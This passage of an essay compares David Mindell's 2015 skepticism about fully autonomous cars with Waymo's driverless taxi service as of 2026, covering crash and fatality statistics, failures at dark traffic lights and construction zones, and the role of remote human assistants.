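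Mindell came closest to answering this at Google, when he described a car from the DARPA Grand Challenge, a Pentagon-sponsored contest for driverless vehicles in the 2000s. The car had a configuration file with 1,300 settings that people had to enter by hand. He was curious how many a modern car had, and said there was still "a lot of tweaking" inside any AI system. He also told an interviewer on the radio station KQED that "all software embeds human values", as MIT News reported. Both points apply to software that learns, because people still choose its data and goals, including how a car should trade speed against safety.

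But the critics were asking whether the car could cope without a driver, which can't be judged from the settings. Mindell described full autonomy to IEEE Spectrum as the idea that engineers have understood the driving task and its environment "completely before the trip begins". Learning weakens this argument, along with Kinsey's worry about the assumptions he programmed into his vehicles. Part of the argument still holds, because the learning also happens before the trip and the street may contain something new. Mindell's evidence from hand-programmed machines is little help in judging how often a car would meet something new, or whether it would handle it badly.

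### The money in removing the driver

Critics also argued that cars offered a much bigger reward for full autonomy than anything in Mindell's book. A commenter on Overcoming Bias said that removing the pilot wouldn't make a flight much cheaper, so airlines had little reason to make passengers accept it. Removing the driver from a taxi or truck would save more. On Slashdot, one user pointed out that paying somebody to "babysit the automation" in a truck saves little compared with paying them to drive it. Newdaddy asked why the owner of a ride-hailing service would keep a driver in every car if a computer could do the job more cheaply. Diablevert thought better cruise control would be a small improvement, but that cars able to travel empty could change how cities use land, because people would no longer need to own or park them.

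Some critics raised the case of people who can't drive. The MetaFilter commenter GuyZero saw no point in giving a blind or epileptic passenger a steering wheel. Hildegarde, whose parents had both lost much of their sight, invited Mindell to explain to them why a driverless car would restrict their freedom, perhaps "while he drives them home from the grocery store". Mindell had told MIT News that people were not comfortable giving up control of driving to "a big, opaque corporation". That may be true, but Hildegarde's parents could no longer drive and had something to gain from a driverless car.

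When IEEE Spectrum asked about people who would rather sit in a "cocoon" than drive, Mindell replied that such cars would have niche uses, but that everywhere else there should be people to reduce the risks. He also quoted the chief of BMW, who said that customers like driving, so it would be crazy to cut them out of the loop. This is a good reason for BMW to keep the steering wheel in its cars, but it doesn't apply to trucking companies or to taxi passengers, who aren't driving anyway.

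He had better evidence in the story of the Predator drone. According to Guarino's interview, its designers imagined an aircraft so independent that it wouldn't need a ground station. It ended up needing more than 150 people to operate. Mindell had also found that remote undersea vehicles were neither cheaper nor safer than engineers had expected. If a driverless taxi needs a large staff, the savings disappear. That would be a serious reply to the economic objection, but Mindell told the Predator story to show that people remain in the system and didn't work out what it meant for the cost of a taxi. One commenter on Overcoming Bias wrote as though Mindell had replied that the book dealt with the economics, and asked for "some accessible comment" instead.

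### How much human involvement counts

Guarino asked Mindell whether telling a car to take you home, and having it drive you there, would count as part of the wrapper of human control. Mindell asked in return whether you could change the route on the way, or in response to something you saw. "You pretty quickly end at some human role," he said. Asked whether a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, was fully autonomous, he replied that it still needs maintenance and has to do the job people want. He also predicted that regulators would never approve a driverless car "without a big red stop button".

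A passenger with a stop button has some control but isn't driving, and can be blind or half asleep. Google could give its passengers the button and keep the rest of its plan. A commenter on Overcoming Bias mocked such a broad idea of human control by noting that passengers also have to load their own luggage, and concluded that talk of full automation means little until somebody defines its boundaries.

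The MetaFilter users had a more practical discussion of where the people controlling the cars might be. One user, tavella, had recently got stuck behind a parade and imagined a driverless car waiting there for hours. GuyZero replied that a remote operator could get the car around it. Tavella then said that such a car was "not fully autonomous", but expected two kinds of vehicle to develop: ordinary cars with better autopilots, and fleets of driverless cars with a person on call for situations too complicated for the AI. This forecast was more useful than most of what Mindell or his interviewers offered, and its driverless fleets would keep his wrapper of human control without needing a driver in the car.

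### The bet on Level 4

One commenter on Overcoming Bias offered to bet Mindell that a Level 4 car would reach mass production (more than 10,000 vehicles a year) before 2030. The commenter hadn't read the book, but expected this to take four to ten years and offered 2-to-1 odds on up to $100. At those odds, Mindell should have accepted if he thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that no such car would meet the deadline. Google was more optimistic. Fortune (2015) reported that Google hoped to commercialize its technology by 2020.

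The bet usefully gave the argument about pace a number and a date, but the commenter didn't say which definition of Level 4 applied. On SAE International's scale, a Level 4 car can be limited to set places and conditions. The U.S. road safety agency had its own scale, and according to Knowledge at Wharton, MacDuffie described a Level 4 vehicle on that scale as "truly autonomous". Under SAE's definition, a factory could meet the bet's terms by making 10,000 cars a year for a few carefully mapped cities, even if people everywhere else still drove themselves.

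## How his claims compare with driverless cars by 2026

In 2015 Mindell expected fully autonomous vehicles only in niches such as college campuses and military bases. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Waymo, Google's former car project, was providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets with nobody in the driver's seat. This counts against his forecast, but people still help the cars remotely, which fits his description of robots as dependent on people.

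### Driverless taxis on ordinary streets

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began a limited service in Austin in 2024. The dates come from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund. Mindell expected driverless cars to work in niches where somebody controls who else uses the road. Nobody does that in downtown San Francisco, so he was wrong about the kind of place where these cars would work.

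Mindell was closer on how much driving driverless cars would do. In February 2026 Waymo's cars covered about four million miles a week. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounted for about one mile in 15,000. Almost all other cars still had drivers. Waymo's main cities also get very little snow, a condition in which Mindell thought a driver would have to do more. Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere a person can, do not yet exist.

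### Injury crashes

Mindell also asked who had demonstrated a fully autonomous car that was safer, and Waymo now has a serious answer. Through June 2026, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had about 180 injury crashes, 82 percent fewer than the roughly 1,020 Waymo would have expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

Waymo counts its own crashes from its mandatory reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. For human drivers, it uses police records from the counties where its cars operate. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, and counts crashes regardless of fault. Since about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, Waymo raises the human figure to account for these. This adjustment favors Waymo, but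 without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. Crashes that set off an airbag were 82 percent less frequent, without any such adjustment.

The IIHS researchers made their own comparison using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Then they judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The results varied widely by city. The overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, where there was little data. The researchers still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage,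 which no other company provides.

Six months earlier, David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, had argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) that the question was unsettled. He interviewed independent researchers who were not convinced by the industry's figures. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's transportation technology center, told him he had not seen any unbiased, transparent analysis. The IIHS study has since addressed much of that complaint. Liu also said that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Waymo's comparison partly addresses this by excluding human driving on freeways, but people also drive on other fast roads.

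Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that Waymo's cars in California drive about half their miles empty, with nobody inside to hurt. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, so the airbag figures suggest that empty cars explain little of the difference. Koopman and Liu had a better objection, which is that Waymo often updates its software and a bad update could make the cars more dangerous overnight, so an average over several years may not describe the cars on the road today. More than half of Waymo's miles are newer than the 127 million that Zipper was writing about, so the average is more current, but past driving can't rule out a bad update.

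Zipper also warned that pleasant, convenient robotaxis would lead people to travel more by car. In his example, if the cars were 20 percent safer but total driving grew by 30 percent, there would be 4 percent more crashes. His arithmetic is right, but Waymo and the IIHS measured safety gains far larger than 20 percent. If every car cut injury crashes per mile by 82 percent, people would have to drive more than five times as much before the number of injury crashes rose.

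Mindell said engineers could prevent many crashes without removing the driver, so the most relevant comparison is between driverless cars and drivers who have good automatic help. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which usually have better safety features. These results don't rule out that a very good perfect five could match Waymo, because nobody designed the newer human-driven cars to be one.

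### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are much harder to compare, because they are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock worked out the numbers for the RAND Corporation, a research organization, in 2016. As Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, noted, Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles they drove in 2013. Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a death. To show with confidence *C* that its death rate per mile is no higher than *F*, it needs

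*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *F*).

With *C* at 0.95 and *F* at 0.0000000109, *n* is about 275 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would cause an average of about three deaths over that distance, and would have only a 5 percent chance of causing none. A fleet that drives 275 million miles without a death is therefore probably no more dangerous than the average driver.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost enough, but they include fatal crashes. Zipper counted two in the first 127 million miles, neither of them directly Waymo's responsibility. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes one from January 2025. An empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a human driver in a Tesla hit the line of stopped cars at 98 miles an hour. The Tesla killed a person in another car, which then bumped the Waymo. The Waymo was clearly not to blame,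 but if researchers drop such crashes from Waymo's record, they should also drop crashes in which a human driver was blameless from the human record.

With two deaths, the requirement rises to about 580 million miles, and each further death raises it again. Koopman estimated that a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles. The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark for Waymo, since it covers freeways, country roads and motorcycles.

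Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided 127 million miles by two deaths and told Zipper that this gave Waymo a higher death rate than the average American driver, who goes about 80 million miles per death. But at the average driver's rate, two or more deaths would occur in 127 million miles nearly half the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The two rates are also calculated differently. When someone dies in a collision between two cars, the national rate includes one death and the miles of both cars, while Waymo's rate includes the whole death but only the Waymo's miles. This makes Waymo look worse than it is and the RAND threshold somewhat too strict.

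Injuries are about seventy times more common than deaths, at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. By the same formula, a fleet would need about four million injury-free miles to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Waymo's cars had 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, a gap far too large to be chance. Waymo counts crashes that kill or seriously injure somebody together, and its cars had about 3 of these against an expected 58. This is good evidence that the cars prevent serious harm, but it can't be used to calculate a death rate, and Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

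The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* called Zipper's headline "completely wrong". The headline was wrong about injury crashes, at least on the streets where Waymo operates, but Zipper was right about deaths.

### What the cars still can't handle

In 2015 Mindell said people underestimate how much drivers do when something small goes wrong, giving a broken traffic light as an example. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Zipper reported that many Waymos stopped where they were and jammed major intersections. Liu told him that in about 95 percent of cases where an autonomous vehicle crashes or gives up control, the situation would be routine for a person, which is very close to Mindell's argument. A car that stops in an intersection may hurt nobody, so injury statistics can be excellent even when cars fail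 at something most drivers manage.

Construction zones have caused Waymo more trouble with regulators. The company began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. It suspended them nationwide in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, then gradually resumed them from late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Separately, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit, but it again stopped driverless freeway rides in every city. It continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

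Mindell imagined a car that keeps its own lane on the highway and leaves harder driving to the person. Waymo did nearly the reverse: its cars drove themselves through crowded cities, and it put people back at the wheel on freeways. Mindell was right that unexpected situations would remain a problem, but they have not stopped Waymo from running a large service. That is hard to reconcile with his remark that Google had to solve the problem "100% perfectly".

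Waymo also issued a voluntary software recall in December 2025 because its cars kept driving past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, suggested that a flawed software update could be responsible. Waymo declined to address that possibility directly when Zipper asked. The cars share the same faults, which is a disadvantage compared with human drivers, who make their mistakes separately, but one good repair can improve the whole fleet at once.

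### People who advise the cars

A Waymo can request help from a person when it encounters something it can't interpret. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its remote assistants answer specific requests from the car's software, which can use or reject their advice, and that they don't continuously watch the cars. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

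Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week. Even if the assistants were always busy, they could spend an average of less than two minutes on each ride. They can't be driving the cars for whole journeys, though a few seconds of advice at the right moment could still matter a great deal.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often that happens. Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies after a Senate hearing in February 2026, at which Waymo revealed that some of its assistants worked in the Philippines. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that he then asked NHTSA to investigate.

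The companies give their remote staff different powers. In replies published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Tesla wrote that its remote staff could drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. At Waymo, only a US team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

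The day after the hearing, Koopman wrote in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo's testimony had dodged the question of whether its assistants were drivers. The company had called an assistant's answer "just one additional input". Koopman pointed out that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also just one input to a computer. He argued that an assistant who tells the car the color of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. He wrote that a Waymo arguably drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds whenever it asks for help.

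Level 2 is a poor fit because a Level 2 driver must watch the road constantly and step in without being asked. But Koopman was right that an assistant's answer can decide what the car does. Federal investigators found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on wrong information from an assistant. The software could have rejected the advice but didn't. Koopman also argued that what matters is whether the car and its assistants are acceptably safe together. Waymo's crash figures measure that combination, so Waymo has shown that a car with remote help is safer than a human driver, but nobody has shown how safe the car would be without that help.

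### Whether this is the involvement Mindell predicted

The assistants are a clear example of Mindell's wrapper of human control. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, made a similar point to Sataua: "It is not autonomous driving." He called it highly automated, with many people behind the scenes. Mindell's description still holds, because by his definition a Waymo that needs human help isn't fully autonomous.

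His forecast for cars was more specific, though. He expected drivers to choose how much automation to use, as Armstrong did. In a Waymo, the software decides when to involve a person and whether to follow that person's advice. The person may be on another continent and will probably be helping a different car a minute later. Tavella, the MetaFilter commenter who in 2015 imagined driverless fleets with a person on call, came much closer to describing this than Mindell did.

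Staffing also affects how much money removing the driver saves. The Predator drone needed more than 150 people to operate, while one Waymo assistant covers 43 cars, but the assistants are only part of Waymo's staff. Waymo told Markey that it was creating thousands of jobs for mechanics, professional drivers and operations experts when it had just over 3,000 cars. Mindell's observation that work moves elsewhere when a machine takes over a task looks sound here, and it is still unclear how much cheaper a driverless taxi will be.

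### Mindell's later forecast and the state of the bet

In 2020 Mindell published *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy*, a brief for an MIT task force on the future of work, with Erik Stayton and John Leonard, the engineer who had filmed his own difficult left turn. They expected that cars with no safety driver aboard would take at least a decade to come into wide use and would arrive region by region. They also thought human workers would remain essential to running them. This forecast has proved much more accurate than the one about niches. Waymo has expanded one city at a time, and in 2026 most Americans still couldn't hail a driverless car where they lived.

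The brief came out before most of Waymo's growth. Mindell does not appear to have replied publicly to the company's crash figures or to the 2026 dispute over its assistants, so it is hard to say whether he would now see a Waymo as evidence that his prediction failed or as another robot with people involved in its operation.

A commenter offered him a bet that more than 10,000 Level 4 cars would be produced in a single year before 2030. Waymo's production hasn't settled the bet, since its fleet in February 2026, built up over several years, was less than a third of that number. The commenter had expected mass production within four to ten years, and the ten years ran out at the end of 2025, but the deadline for the bet was still three years away. Tesla makes far more than 10,000 cars a year and has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, but the cars it sells to the public don't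 count toward the total. Level 4 describes what a car's automation can do in use, and the "Full Self-Driving" feature in those cars still required constant human supervision in early 2026.
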